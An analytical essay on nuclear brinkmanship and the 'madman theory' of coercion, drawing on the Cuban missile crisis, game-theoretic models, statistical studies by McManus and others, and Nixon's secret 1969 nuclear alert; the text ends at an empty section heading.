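In the autumn of 1962 the Soviet Union began secretly installing nuclear missiles in Cuba that could reach Washington and most other large American cities. President Kennedy saw photographs of the missiles on 16 October. His advisers first considered only military attacks, but he chose a naval blockade, which he announced on 22 October along with a demand that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw them.

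Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven't got but one more day*, argue that a simple threat of nuclear war doesn't explain why Khrushchev withdrew the missiles from Cuba, because such a war would have been as terrible for Kennedy as for Khrushchev. In their account, the blockade created a risk of war that Khrushchev could end by withdrawing. The risk had to be high enough to move him and low enough for Kennedy to tolerate, but neither leader could reliably keep it within that range.

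Nearly every source of chance on Schelling's list appeared during the crisis. The US Navy largely followed its standard blockade procedures, although the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had told it to use softer ones. An American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters that took off to meet it carried nuclear-tipped missiles, as was routine during an alert. On 27 October a local Soviet commander interpreted his orders more broadly than Moscow intended, and a missile shot down another U-2 over Cuba. Fidel Castro ordered his gunners to fire on American aircraft and refused a Soviet request to stop.

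The same day, American ships confronted a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. According to a recent history that Dixit and colleagues retell, the submarine had surfaced when American aircraft dropped flares to take photographs. The captain thought he was under attack and ordered the crew to dive and ready the torpedo. Another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, was still outside because a signalman ahead of him had got stuck in the conning tower with his searchlight. From there Arkhipov saw the American destroyer signal an apology, and the captain cancelled the order.

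The submarine shows a weakness in brinkmanship. Like the secret doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, the torpedo put no pressure on the Americans because they didn't know about it, but it could still have started a nuclear war.

Estimates of the risk varied widely. Ellsberg, who served in one of the working groups, and his immediate superiors put the chance of war between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. They reasoned that Khrushchev had to back down because the United States had far more nuclear weapons. On the day the blockade took effect, Kennedy thought the chance was 20 per cent, and other accounts attribute to him a later figure of "between one out of three and even". Ellsberg eventually concluded that the higher estimates were right, because the junior staff hadn't known how much control the leaders were losing.

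Those figures are hard to reconcile with the idea of a critical risk. Accepting a one-in-three chance of war makes sense only if the gap between winning and nuclear war is at most three times the gap between winning and conceding. Few people would consider the gap that small. Kennedy may not have thought conceding was safe, since he expected the Soviets to use the missiles to push the Western powers out of Berlin. He may also have learned how large the risk was only after he was already taking it. In either case, he had not chosen in advance how much risk of war to accept.

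Dixit and colleagues model the crisis as a game of chicken with thirteen steps, one for each day. At every step, each side can concede. If neither does, disaster may strike, with a probability that rises each day and that neither side controls. Each side knows how bad disaster would be for itself but not for the other. The sides that fear disaster most concede early, so the longer a crisis lasts, the tougher the remaining opponents are. Dixit and colleagues run the model with numbers based on participants' estimates and get risks they call frighteningly high.

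A much smaller version shows why a gradual approach needn't be safer. Winning is worth 10, conceding alone is worth −10, and both sides get 0 if both concede. Disaster brings each side a loss between 0 and 90, with every amount equally likely. If there is only one step, and disaster is certain unless somebody concedes, each side holds out when its loss would be below 30. That happens one time in three, so the chance of disaster is one in nine, or 11 per cent. Adding an earlier step, at which joint defiance carries only a 10 per cent risk of disaster, raises the total chance to about 17 per cent. Each side concedes at that earlier step only about 11 per cent of the time, since waiting carries little risk and the other might give way first. A mild first step lets leaders avoid an immediate choice between surrender and war, as the blockade did, but it can also draw in sides that would otherwise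 have conceded.

It's hard to say how much the risk contributed to the settlement. The Soviet leadership had decided on 22 October, before Kennedy's speech, not to let the crisis lead to war. By 25 October it was willing to withdraw the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba, though it meant to seek a better deal first. Much of the worst danger therefore came after the Soviets had privately accepted the main American demand. Waiting also gained them Kennedy's secret agreement to remove American missiles from Turkey. But Khrushchev apparently decided to back down before he received that offer, so it doesn't fully explain his decision either. The case fits Schelling's account of pressure, but also a more ordinary bargain in which each side got something it wanted.

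### Chance and choice

Schelling's argument leaves out a step between an accident and a war. A slipping climber falls whether or not they want to, but a government whose plane has been shot down still has to decide what to do next. Pauly and McDermott (2022), in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, argue that theorists have too often treated escalation after an accident as automatic. Unless someone has built a machine that launches by itself, a person has to choose to use nuclear weapons. Pauly and McDermott compare an accident to a fall onto a lower ledge, where an injured climber can still decide whether to climb back up.

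H-Diplo's *Policy Roundtable II-5* (2023) makes the point that governments do not lose their freedom to choose just because a crisis is subject to chance. The incidents in Cuba support this. Khrushchev responded to the stray U-2 with a protest, and the submarine's captain put his torpedo away. The historian Marc Trachtenberg had made a related argument about the mobilisations before the First World War.

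This seems to bring back the problem that chance was supposed to solve. If a rational leader would never choose mutual destruction and always has the choice, an accident shouldn't frighten anyone. Powell similarly concluded in a 1985 article that if the final irrational act is implausible, there is nothing to leave to chance. Pauly and McDermott answer that people under extreme stress don't reliably act in their own interest, and that everyone knows this about everyone else. An accident creates pressure because nobody can be sure how a frightened or humiliated leader will respond to it.

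They distinguish three ways in which chance can produce leverage. An accident can confront leaders with a provocation they didn't expect, though they still choose how to respond. Leaders can also lose control of themselves, by panicking or acting on a false alarm. Finally, they can lose control of others, as when a commander uses authority they delegated earlier. Only in this last case can the war start without the leader's decision, and even then the opponent has to decide how to reply.

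Psychology can also weaken the threat. Pauly and McDermott note that leaders tend to overestimate their own control over events and to see an adversary as more unified than it is. Leaders who overestimate their control will underestimate the chance of an accident, so they will feel less pressure to concede. Those who see the adversary as too unified are more likely to mistake an accident for a deliberate attack and retaliate. Together, the two biases can make a crisis more dangerous without making either side more willing to settle.

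Pauly and McDermott support their theory with examples but don't measure how much leverage each mechanism provides. They do identify the role of human decisions, which Schelling's climbers leave out. Two climbers roped together on loose ground can die without either choosing to, whereas most routes to nuclear war involve somebody's decision. The opponent's fear then depends partly on what kind of person will make that decision. Pauly and McDermott separate their argument from madman theory, since any normal person can lose their temper or misread a radar screen. Still, if an opponent's doubts about a leader's self-control can create pressure, the leader has an obvious reason to encourage those doubts.

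## A reputation for irrationality: the argument and its tests

Daniel Ellsberg examined that reason in "The Political Uses of Madness", one of six public lectures he gave on the art of coercion, in Boston on 26 March 1959. He had spoken on blackmail and madness at Henry Kissinger's Harvard seminar before the series began, according to History News Network.

*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) starts from the familiar problem that a threat is hard to believe when carrying it out would also hurt the threatener.

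Ellsberg offered one solution in his madness lecture. As the political scientist Roseanne McManus recounts in *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (2019), he imagined a blackmailer who threatens another state with war unless it meets a demand. If war would be very damaging, the blackmailer is more likely to succeed by being "convincingly mad".

Ellsberg had two kinds of madness in mind. One is unpredictability, where the target comes to believe that the blackmailer "is at least 1% likely to do anything". This is most useful against a target that will tolerate only a tiny risk of war. The other is having abnormal aims. Such a blackmailer may be consistent and rational, but either doesn't mind the losses a war would bring or will accept nothing short of total victory. Conrad's chemist with his hand on the detonator is mad in this second way.

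Ellsberg later told McManus that he had meant to warn Americans how their adversaries might behave, and his main example was Hitler. Richard Nixon named the theory a decade after Ellsberg described it, though Ellsberg didn't think Nixon had got the idea from him.

Schelling similarly wrote that many attributes of rationality "are strategic disabilities in certain conflict situations". Besides the chemist, he gave the example of mental patients who get their way because others believe their threats of suicide. However, *War with Crazy Types* (Acharya and Grillo, 2015) lists him among the scholars who did not consider the madman strategy effective in the nuclear age, and Kissinger among its supporters. Schelling's two views are consistent, because a trait that strengthens a threat may still be one that no sensible government should copy.

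### How likely a madman has to be

Take the target from Schelling's model of fractional threats, which gains 1 from unpunished defiance and loses *X* from punishment. This time there is no lottery. A sane threatener never carries out the threat, and a madman always does. If the target puts the probability that it faces a madman at *m*, defying is worth (1 − *m*) − *mX* on average. The target therefore yields if

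*m* > 1/(1 + *X*).

A leader only has to convince others that he might be mad. When *X* is 9, a suspicion of just over 10 per cent is enough, and once *X* is above 99, so is Ellsberg's 1 per cent.

This is the same limit as for a fractional threat, but here the probability describes the target's doubt about a person instead of the odds in a lottery. The threatener needs no device to stop him from overruling the result, but the target can settle its doubt by defying him once. If a madman always punishes defiance, the target learns that the threatener is sane the first time he fails to punish it, whereas escaping punishment in a lottery that punishes one act of defiance in ten doesn't help the target predict the next draw.

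A target that expects more disputes with the same leader therefore has a stronger reason to test him. Suppose there will be ten disputes, and the target defies him in the first. If he punishes the target, it loses 9 and obeys from then on. If he doesn't, it can safely defy him every time and gain 10 in total. Testing him is worthwhile unless *m* is above 10/19, or about 53 per cent. For a single dispute, the threshold is 10 per cent.

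### Sparing those who comply

So far the madman has been oddly well behaved, since he never hurts anyone who gives in. Suppose instead that he attacks with probability *s* even after the target complies. Complying now costs the target *msX* on average, and it yields only if

*m* > 1/(1 + *X*(1 − *s*)).

The table shows how the threshold rises when *X* is 9.

| Chance that the madman attacks after compliance (*s*) | Suspicion needed for the target to yield (*m*) |
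|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 |
| 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 1 |

The last row shows the assurance problem. The target gains nothing by complying even if it is certain that it faces a madman, and if it has any doubt, it does better to defy. The same formula applies to accidents that happen after compliance, except that the cause here is the madman's temper instead of faulty equipment.

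The numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured *m* or *s* for a real leader. They also make the problem look easier to overcome when the stakes are huge. If *X* is 999 and *s* is 0.9, a suspicion of about 1 per cent is still enough. But this assumes that an attack after compliance would do no more harm than the punishment for defiance, and conceding often leaves the target weaker. Suppose *X* is 9, but the harm from an attack rises to 18 once the target has given up a fortified border. The threat then stops working when *s* is only 0.5, because the target faces the same average loss from the madman whether it complies or defies him.

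Andrew Kydd and McManus found a similar effect in a formal model, which McManus summarises. In the model, a state can still attack a target that has met its demand. If the state would lose less by fighting, its threat is more believable, but it may find it harder to get its way peacefully, because the target is afraid to weaken itself by making concessions.

A leader who tries to look mad can't choose *m* and *s* separately, because the behaviour that makes punishment seem likely also makes him seem dangerous to those who comply. If mild eccentricity gives him an *m* of 0.15 and an *s* of 0.1, and *X* is 9, the threshold is 0.11 and the target yields. If wilder behaviour raises *m* to 0.4 and *s* to 0.9, the threshold rises to 0.53 and the target defies him, even though he seems more likely to be mad.

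### When sane leaders act mad

The model so far also assumes that a sane threatener never follows through. But if seeming mad is valuable, a sane leader has a reason to act like a madman, and the opponent knows it. Acharya and Grillo work out the consequences.

In their simplest example, country A either attacks country B or leaves it in peace. If A attacks, B surrenders or retaliates. If B retaliates, A chooses between an armistice and total war. A sane government in A would choose the armistice. B prefers an armistice to surrender, so it would retaliate. A prefers peace to an attack that ends in an armistice, so it never attacks if everyone knows that both governments are sane.

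Now suppose B believes there is a 1 per cent chance that A is crazy, meaning that A always attacks and always answers retaliation with total war. B gets 1 from surrendering, 1.1 from an armistice and 0 from total war, so retaliating is worthwhile only if B is at least 91 per cent sure that A is sane.

If a sane A never attacked, B would take an attack as proof that A was crazy and surrender, so a sane A would want to attack. If a sane A always attacked, B would learn nothing from an attack, remain 99 per cent sure that A was sane, and retaliate, so a sane A would prefer peace. In the only equilibrium, a sane A attacks about 10 per cent of the time, just often enough to leave B 91 per cent sure of A's sanity after an attack. B retaliates about 91 per cent of the time.

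The chance of war is about 10 per cent, ten times the chance that A is crazy. Around nine in ten of these wars are between two sane governments. A sane A gains nothing on average from taking this risk, because B retaliates just often enough to make attacking worth no more than peace.

In the full model, either side may be crazy and B can offer a settlement. Acharya and Grillo describe two motives that each side has: a reputation motive to seem crazy and get better terms, and a defence motive to stand firm so that the other side doesn't feign madness too often. When both sides are very probably sane, the two motives cancel out and feigning madness is again worth nothing on average. Each side would do better if it could commit to feigning less often, but nobody would believe the commitment.

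Pretending to be crazy becomes worthwhile for a country when its opponent already thinks it fairly likely to be crazy. Pretending can stop being worthwhile if the opponent may well be crazy too. A leader whom everyone considers sane therefore shouldn't expect to gain from a sudden show of madness. This fits badly with the popular version of the theory, in which anyone can adopt the strategy when it suits them.

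Other models give madman theory more support. In one by Andrew Little and Thomas Zeitzoff, which McManus also describes, preferences evolve over generations. Evolution may favour "irrationally tough" types, who get better offers because they reject low ones even when fighting would leave them worse off.

The crazy types in Acharya and Grillo's model may also be easier to satisfy than real ones. A crazy A always accepts a generous enough offer, and that ends the dispute, so *s* is 0 in the terms used above. The model therefore leaves out the assurance problem, and feigning madness still often gains nothing.

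### Four ways to seem mad

McManus argues that whether madness works depends on the kind of madness, because people use the word for very different behaviour. Some leaders seem to weigh consequences rationally but have extreme preferences. They may care little about losses in war, enjoy running risks or value some prize far more than others would. Others seem to act without weighing consequences, at least sometimes, usually because they are angry. Either trait can be situational (limited to certain issues or triggers) or dispositional (affecting everything the leader does). McManus predicts the following effects on a leader's chances of coercing an opponent.

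| | Extreme preferences | Failure to weigh consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Situational | Helpful | Potentially helpful |
| Dispositional | Harmful | Harmful |

The most successful of these leaders would accept any loss to get one province but is moderate about everything else. The opponent believes the threat and can hand over the province without expecting another demand next year. In the model, *m* is close to 1 and *s* is close to 0.

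A leader who loses his temper only when defied also leaves his opponents a safe way out. But they can't be sure that his anger will lead to war, and some who would give in if war were certain will take the chance. McManus cites supporting evidence from Seanon Wong's work on the Berlin crisis, where anger had an influence when it came from usually stoic leaders. An outburst from someone who is always angry carries less information about the issue at hand.

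Leaders with extreme preferences about everything, by contrast, make credible threats, but an opponent who gives in expects more demands. If war seems unavoidable, the opponent may prefer to fight now, before the leader gets stronger. Leaders who attack because of mood swings or delusions do even worse, since they may attack no matter what the opponent does.

The most effective madman is therefore highly predictable. His goals are unusual, but his opponents know exactly what will happen if they refuse. The typology gives little support to leaders who try to be unpredictable.

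It also makes madman theory less distinctive. In the earlier crisis example, B outlasted A because B had more to lose by conceding, and nobody would call B mad for that. If the version that works best is caring intensely about one issue, ordinary resolve can explain most of its success.

McManus illustrates each type with a case: Hitler's demand for the Sudetenland, Khrushchev over Berlin, Saddam Hussein against George W. Bush, and Muammar Gaddafi against Ronald Reagan. She treats these as a plausibility check, because other factors also affected the outcomes. She also sets aside uncertainty about which type a leader is, though real opponents have to guess and can guess wrong. British officials gave way over the Sudetenland partly because they believed, or hoped, that Hitler's extreme aims were limited to uniting Germans.

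### Leaders whom the press calls mad

*Crazy Like a Fox?* (McManus, 2021) was the first large statistical test of madman theory. McManus scored leaders' reputations using the words for madness that news reports applied to them. Her main dataset has 62,384 observations, each of one leader facing another in a particular year. The leader has a strong reputation for madness in about 0.5 per cent of them and a slight one in 12 per cent.

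She looked at whether one state started a military dispute with another, to measure how well the second state's leader deterred attacks in general. She also looked at whether the target of a dispute responded by threatening, displaying or using force. If madness helps leaders coerce others, fewer states should start disputes with them, and fewer of their targets should resist.

A coding error in her measure of relative military power affected all the main results. The figures below are the corrected ones she published.

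On deterrence, the results clearly contradict madman theory. Other states were more likely to start disputes with leaders who had a reputation for madness. The original article put the increase at about 1.4 times for a slight reputation, and the estimated effect of a strong one is far larger. That larger effect held under nearly every change McManus made to the analysis, including using different cut-offs for "strong", using different sets of countries and counting only disputes in which people died.

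The findings on resistance are less secure. Targets resisted in 42 per cent of the 759 disputes. They were more likely to resist when the leader who started the dispute had a strong reputation for madness, by 15 percentage points on a rough calculation from McManus's estimates. A slight reputation had no clear effect. But leaders with strong reputations started only about 14 of the disputes. The effect disappears when McManus averages reputations over five years, and it is no longer statistically significant when she leaves out quoted words. It also disappears among disputes in which the initiator wanted to change the status quo, which are the closest to the theory.

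Earlier results from this research, published by LSE (2017), suggested the opposite. Targets responded in kind to 57 per cent of disputes started by a "sane" leader, and less often when the leader was "really mad". Because the finding changed direction between versions of the same project, it deserves little weight as evidence for either side.

Another result in the corrected tables is awkward for the theory. Leaders with a strong reputation for madness were less likely than others to respond with threats or force when a state started a dispute with them. The estimate accounts for military strength, though it too weakens in some of the checks. An opponent who studied this record would find little evidence that such leaders punish every act of defiance.

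### Weak leaders and a corrected result

The coding error most affected McManus's test of whether the effect of a reputation for madness depends on the two sides' relative military power. After the correction, a slight reputation makes targets less likely to resist, but only if the initiator has less than about 40 per cent of the two countries' combined military capabilities. Above that share, it makes no clear difference. A strong reputation does more harm as the initiator's share grows.

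The assurance problem would predict this. A weak country has limited ability to demand more after its opponent concedes, so the opponent can give in with less risk. A powerful country can take the first concession and then attack anyway. A leader with a slight reputation for irrationality and a small army may therefore raise *m* without raising *s* much.

But the results on deterrence don't fit this explanation. A reputation for madness invited more disputes when the leader was relatively weak, whereas the assurance problem should be worst for strong leaders. McManus suggests that the problem may be greater between countries already in conflict. Another possibility is that other states find it easier to pick fights with a weak leader whom nobody wants to defend.

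She concludes that the main beneficiaries seem to be militarily weak leaders who appear only slightly mad. Most readers wouldn't think of these leaders as madmen, and a superpower couldn't use their strategy.

### What a reputation measures

Madman theory concerns what rival governments privately believe, and news reports are indirect evidence of that. Journalists may call a leader crazy because he behaves strangely, because he is brutal or because their own government is already quarrelling with him. A government preparing to use force also has a reason to call its enemy mad.

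McManus tried to deal with this by using each leader's reputation from the year before and accounting for how many disputes the leader had recently started. In separate checks, she used only sources from outside the United States and removed English-speaking Western countries from the data. Leaders with strong reputations still attracted more disputes. But the estimated effect fell by about two fifths when she compared only pairs of countries that had clashed in the previous 15 years. Some of the effect therefore probably reflects old hostility that produced both the reputation and the new dispute.

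No adjustment of this kind can fully separate the effects of a reputation from the effects of the conduct that earned it. A leader who invades a neighbour may be called mad and then face threats from many countries, but those countries may be reacting only to the invasion.

When people call a leader "mad", a researcher also can't tell which of McManus's four types they have in mind. If one type helps and two do harm, an average across all four may describe none of them. The average effect in her data is harmful, but the rare leader who seems extreme about a single issue may still benefit.

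Success may also be hard to see because, as with nuclear threats, a leader who frightens opponents into conceding before a dispute starts leaves no dispute to count. The deterrence data partly address this objection because they include years without a dispute, and leaders with reputations for madness had fewer such years. But the data cover only whether a dispute started, so they would not show concessions that a frightened neighbour made quietly.

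Finally, none of this tests whether a sane leader can acquire such a reputation on purpose. McManus notes Sechser and Fuhrmann's finding that Nixon, Khrushchev and the North Korean leadership all failed to convince their opponents that they were mad enough to carry out nuclear threats. She leaves open how reputations for madness form and whether anyone can create one deliberately.

### Reputations assigned at random

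Survey experiments avoid some of these problems. Researchers randomly assign people different versions of a scenario, so a leader's supposed madness can't be the result of past conflicts.

Schwartz (2023), in *Madman or Mad Genius?*, ran five such experiments and reached a more favourable conclusion than most earlier work. Perceived madness gave leaders a limited advantage in bargaining with foreign adversaries. It also did them significant harm at home, which Schwartz argues could make the strategy less effective.

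Those domestic costs may lead a foreign opponent to wait instead of conceding, if it expects that a leader whose own public thinks he is unstable will lose support or that his colleagues will try to restrain him. It is also hard for a leader to look mad abroad and stable at home, because both audiences can watch the same speech.

The experimental results don't necessarily contradict McManus's statistics. A person reading about one invented crisis may think mainly about whether the leader will carry out the threat, which is a question about *m*, where madness helps. A real government also has to consider what he will demand next year and what it will have left to resist him with. Those questions are about *s*, where madness does harm.

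CEIBS's *Crazy Like a Fox?*, the summary of a talk at the China Europe International Business School, describes newer research that uses several methods, including a survey and survey experiments. According to the summary, perceived madness makes threats more credible, but it also makes promises of peace harder to believe, especially when the reputation for madness is very strong. Survey respondents risk nothing by defying an imaginary leader, so experiments like these are better at showing the direction of an effect than how large it would be in a crisis.

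### Asking a madman for a promise

If other governments worry about what a madman will do after they comply, they should seek some assurance from him. Yinlong Li tested this idea in *A Pact with the Devil* (2024), one of the later studies of madness reputations. Cambridge University Press lists it under Crossref Citations, alongside work on economic sanctions (2025) and purges in autocracies (2026).

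Li used McManus's measure to study nonaggression pacts, in which states promise not to attack each other. A leader's strong reputation for madness had a significant effect on whether such pacts formed, but a moderate one did not. The effect was weaker for states far from the leader.

Li gives two reasons why these pacts might form. Neighbours may want a formal promise that reduces the risk of living next to someone dangerous. The leader may also want pacts, to escape diplomatic isolation and soften his reputation. If the second reason matters, some leaders find they have frightened others more than is useful and try to undo part of the effect.

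A pact of this kind suggests that fear of an unprovoked attack affects what governments do, as the assurance problem requires. But it isn't a victory for the madman strategy, because the neighbour gets a promise as well as giving one. It also counts against the most extreme picture of madness, in which the leader attacks at random. A promise from such a leader would be worthless, so governments that seek a pact must think the leader can still keep a bargain.

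## Madman diplomacy from Nixon to Trump

None of these tests shows whether a sane leader can deliberately convince others that he is mad. Several leaders have tried, and the documents they left show where some of the attempts failed.

Seitz and Talmadge (2020), in *The Predictable Hazards of Unpredictability*, sort the failures of madman threats into three problems. A leader has a signalling problem when the target misses the message or can't tell what it means. A credibility problem occurs when the target understands the threat but doesn't believe it. The assurance problem, which also appears in the model above, occurs when the target believes the threat but doubts that yielding would make it safe.

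A madman threat works only if the target understands the message, believes it, and expects to be safe if it yields. Suppose each condition has a 70 per cent chance of being met once the previous ones are met. The target will then yield only about one time in three. The conditions also interfere with each other, because behaviour conspicuous enough for an enemy to notice tends to alarm allies and voters, who then try to restrain the leader.

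### Where Nixon got the idea

Richard Nixon, who had been Dwight Eisenhower's vice-president, concluded from the Korean War that nuclear threats work. Eisenhower believed that a nuclear warning had ended the war, and he told President Johnson in 1965 that he had sent it to China in 1953 through the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru. When a State Department official looked for evidence, he found nothing so specific. By his own notes, Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had told Nehru only that the United States would probably fight harder if the armistice talks failed, and had assumed that Nehru would pass this on. The historians Burr and Kimball (2015) think other considerations mattered far more to Mao Zedong.

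Nixon named the theory during the 1968 campaign, according to H. R. Haldeman, later his chief of staff. *Nuclear Weapons and Nixon’s Madman Theory* (Krepon, 2015) quotes Haldeman's account, in which Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to believe that he "might do anything to stop the war". His aides would quietly pass the word that he was obsessed with communism, that they couldn't restrain him when he was angry, and that he had his hand on the nuclear button.

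Haldeman published this in 1978, and not everyone involved accepted it. Suri's *Richard Nixon's Secret Plan to Bring Peace to Vietnam* recounts a lunch at which Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, denied that a madman theory had ever been in operation. But in a Pentagon official's record of a 1972 conversation, Kissinger explains that the president's strategy was to "push so many chips into the pot" that the other side would think "we might be 'crazy'". The 1972 record is the better evidence because it is older and was not written for publication.

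### A year of threats

Nixon wanted North Vietnam to withdraw its troops from the South when the Americans left, and he hoped the Soviet Union, which armed the North, would press North Vietnam's leaders to agree. Within weeks of his inauguration in 1969, military planners proposed ways to frighten those leaders. One proposal was a real or pretended nuclear escalation, including a visit to the region by experts in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird passed the list on but commented that he was more impressed by its disadvantages than by its prospects.

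That spring the navy began practising mine-laying in the Philippines, so that Hanoi would expect the Americans to close its main port, Haiphong. The exercise failed to intimidate Hanoi, but it alarmed two US Senate investigators, who learned that the navy had shipped 1,000 mines to the Philippines and didn't believe the officer who told them the training was routine.

In July Nixon sent Hanoi an ultimatum through a French intermediary. Unless the Paris peace talks produced a solution by 1 November, he would resort to "measures of great consequence and force". His staff then planned an operation, code-named Duck Hook, to mine and bomb the North. A September draft included two nuclear options, one against mountain passes into Laos and the other against railways to China (National Security Archive, 2023). On 27 September Nixon telephoned Kissinger during a meeting with the Soviet ambassador,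 Anatoly Dobrynin. They had arranged the call so that Kissinger could tell Dobrynin that the train had left the station.

Nixon called off Duck Hook in early October. The Wilson Center's *Nixon's Nuclear Specter* attributes the decision to Hanoi's defiance, dissent inside the administration and fear of the reaction of the American public, with two large antiwar protests due that autumn. The deadline passed without the threatened attack, which gave Hanoi good reason to discount Nixon's next threat.

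The White House was also contradicting the act. In May Kissinger had told Dobrynin that Nixon could accept any political system in South Vietnam, provided a reasonable interval passed after an agreement. This offer to let the communists win later made it hard for Nixon to pass for a man who would do anything to stop them.

### The secret alert

Nixon ordered a worldwide nuclear alert in place of Duck Hook. Between 13 and 30 October 1969, the air force stopped training flights and put more bombers on ground alert. Units kept radio silence, missile submarines put to sea, and warships moved into the Gulf of Aden and the Sea of Japan. American destroyers shadowed Soviet merchant ships bound for Haiphong.

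According to Suri, the last phase, called Giant Lance, began on 27 October, when 18 B-52 bombers took off carrying nuclear weapons and raced towards the Soviet border. But the order that Burr and Kimball published in *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* (2002) put them in a holding pattern over eastern Alaska.

Laird's department told commanders that their actions should be "discernible to the Soviets but should not be threatening", and it left the formal alert level, DEFCON, unchanged. Nixon also wanted to hide the operation from the American public and allies, who would have objected. Seitz and Talmadge point out that planners therefore chose forces that could escape public notice rather than those needed for an attack on Vietnam. Krepon argues that Nixon couldn't scare the Kremlin enough without also scaring the people he was hiding the alert from.

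Even the commanders carrying out the alert had to guess its purpose. On 6 November the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Earle Wheeler, complained to Laird that he couldn't measure its success because "the objectives of the test are unknown". Wheeler had learned from an outline on 9 October that Kissinger wanted to convince the Soviet Union that the United States was getting ready for any eventuality around 1 November. But the outline didn't explain what the Soviets were supposed to do in response.

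### What Moscow and Hanoi noticed

American intelligence agencies watched for a Soviet response throughout the alert. CIA analysts thought that only one of the many communist military moves they had noted was clearly related to it, according to *Possible Communist Reactions to US Military Readiness Tests* (1969), dated 27 October. Censors have removed the description of that move. The analysts saw no "acute concern", such as a general alert in the Soviet Union, and no mention of the American measures in Soviet diplomacy or news media.

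Other events also made the alert harder to interpret. American forces were running a nuclear command exercise and another operation in the Aegean at the same time, and there were crises in Lebanon and Somalia. General Wheeler reported that the Soviet navy had noticed American ships in the Gulf of Aden, and the Joint Chiefs recommended keeping them there. But Somalia's president had just been assassinated and a coup had followed, so the CIA's analysts thought nearby Soviet ships were reacting to events in Somalia rather than to a worldwide alert. The Soviets could therefore detect the American ships without connecting them to Vietnam.

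Historians disagree about how much Moscow understood of the alert. Burr and Kimball wrote in 2015 that no evidence had turned up on the Soviet side, including in diplomats' memoirs, that Moscow was aware of it. Seitz and Talmadge cite later interviews with Soviet policymakers who had noticed American forces changing status but had no idea why. In a 2025 article they add that some in Moscow may have taken the alert as a warning about China, which was then in a border conflict with the Soviet Union.

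That reading may have been right. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* (2011), State Department historians with full access to the classified record found no definitive explanation for the alert. Besides the Vietnam theory, they considered whether Nixon wanted to deter a Soviet nuclear strike on China. The evidence favours the Vietnam theory. On 17 October Haldeman wrote in his diary that Kissinger had "all sorts of signal-type activity" under way to jar the Soviets and North Vietnam, and White House staff filed the intelligence reports on Soviet reactions with their Vietnam papers. But if historians with the files still can't be certain of the alert's purpose, Soviet officers watching ships and bombers had little chance of working it out.

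Kissinger briefly thought the plan was working when Dobrynin asked to see Nixon, and he told Haldeman this might be the big break on Vietnam. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Dobrynin opens the meeting by proposing a date and place for arms control talks, and the two men discuss whether to hold them in Helsinki or Vienna. Krepon says that Dobrynin correctly saw Nixon's mixed messages as a bluff. The Soviets did not change their policy on Vietnam, Hanoi did not change its position in Paris, and there was no armistice until January 1973.

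Nixon's alert and his spoken threats failed for different reasons. The alert didn't work as a signal because nobody could connect it to a demand. The spoken threats were clear enough but lacked credibility, because Soviet officials knew Nixon as a shrewd politician. One of them remarked that he "used to exaggerate his intentions regularly".

### The danger the alert created

The alert was much better at creating risk than at communicating it. Seitz and Talmadge report that it forced the Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, to relax some peacetime safety rules, and that several lapses followed, including a near-accident with a nuclear-armed B-52. The bombers also had to refuel in midair, close to tankers full of jet fuel.

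The alert also risked a misunderstanding, which could have been worse than a crash. That month's command exercise included practice messages ordering the use of nuclear weapons. A defence intelligence officer warned that the Soviets might intercept one while also seeing real bombers stand down and units go silent. Laird wanted to postpone the alert, but Kissinger refused, so the Pentagon cut the exercise back to officials around Washington. China also went on alert during those weeks, and the CIA couldn't tell whether the cause was the Soviet Union, the United States, both or something else.

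Sagan and Suri (2003) concluded in *The Madman Nuclear Alert* that Nixon's alert "produced the worst of all worlds" because it was both ineffective and dangerous. They found that officers fought, ignored or only partly obeyed some of the president's orders and carried out others more vigorously than he had asked, to suit their own organisations. They called the alert "loosely coupled" to what Nixon wanted.

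Loss of control makes Schelling's threats that leave something to chance believable. But it puts pressure only on an opponent who knows about it, and Nixon had hidden the alert too well for his opponent to feel that pressure. As with the Soviet submarine off Cuba, both sides ran the risk without gaining any leverage.

Kissinger told Suri that the operation was a safe warning that backed up earlier threats, and asked, "What were [the Soviets] going to do?" This defence doesn't help the theory, because an alert that everyone knows is safe gives nobody a reason to concede.

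### Khrushchev and Gaddafi

Nixon had already watched the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, try the same tactic. In November 1958 Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to agree a treaty with East Germany, or he would end their access to West Berlin. He made drunken nuclear threats at dinners, which some of his audience took seriously. The British foreign secretary called him "a madman like Hitler capable of anything", and Dulles thought he could be expected to commit irrational acts. Nixon met him in Moscow, watched him go red in the face and pound the table, and decided it was for show.

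Khrushchev also moved nuclear missiles to bases near Berlin, but American intelligence largely missed them until much later. He let the deadline pass and accepted a summit. In 1961 he tried again with President Kennedy. Kennedy said that when he spoke of 70 million deaths in ten minutes, Khrushchev "looked at me as if to say, 'So what?'" Khrushchev then ordered a test of the largest nuclear bomb ever built. By the time it exploded in late October, he had already walled off West Berlin and dropped his wider demand.

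Seitz and Talmadge count this as a failure of signalling and above all of credibility. That seems right for the main demand, since Western troops stayed in Berlin. However, Khrushchev had also asked for negotiations and got a summit, so the threats may have achieved something. Two experienced Western ministers thought he might be mad, but their governments still didn't give way. Nixon, who had seen through him, told *Time* in 1985 that Khrushchev was a master of the art "because he scared the hell out of people".

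Seitz and Talmadge draw on McManus's finding that the Reagan administration thought Muammar Gaddafi of Libya never weighed the consequences of his actions, whatever the issue. Such a leader can't credibly promise to behave well after a concession, so the United States had little to gain by making one. In April 1986, ten days after a bomb killed American soldiers at a West Berlin nightclub, American aircraft struck Libya and hit the compound where Gaddafi lived.

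The case shows that a reputation for madness doesn't protect a weak state from a strong one. It provides less evidence about assurance, because the United States was punishing an attack and could do so at little risk. Seitz and Talmadge acknowledge that American power played a large part in the decision.

### "Fire and fury"

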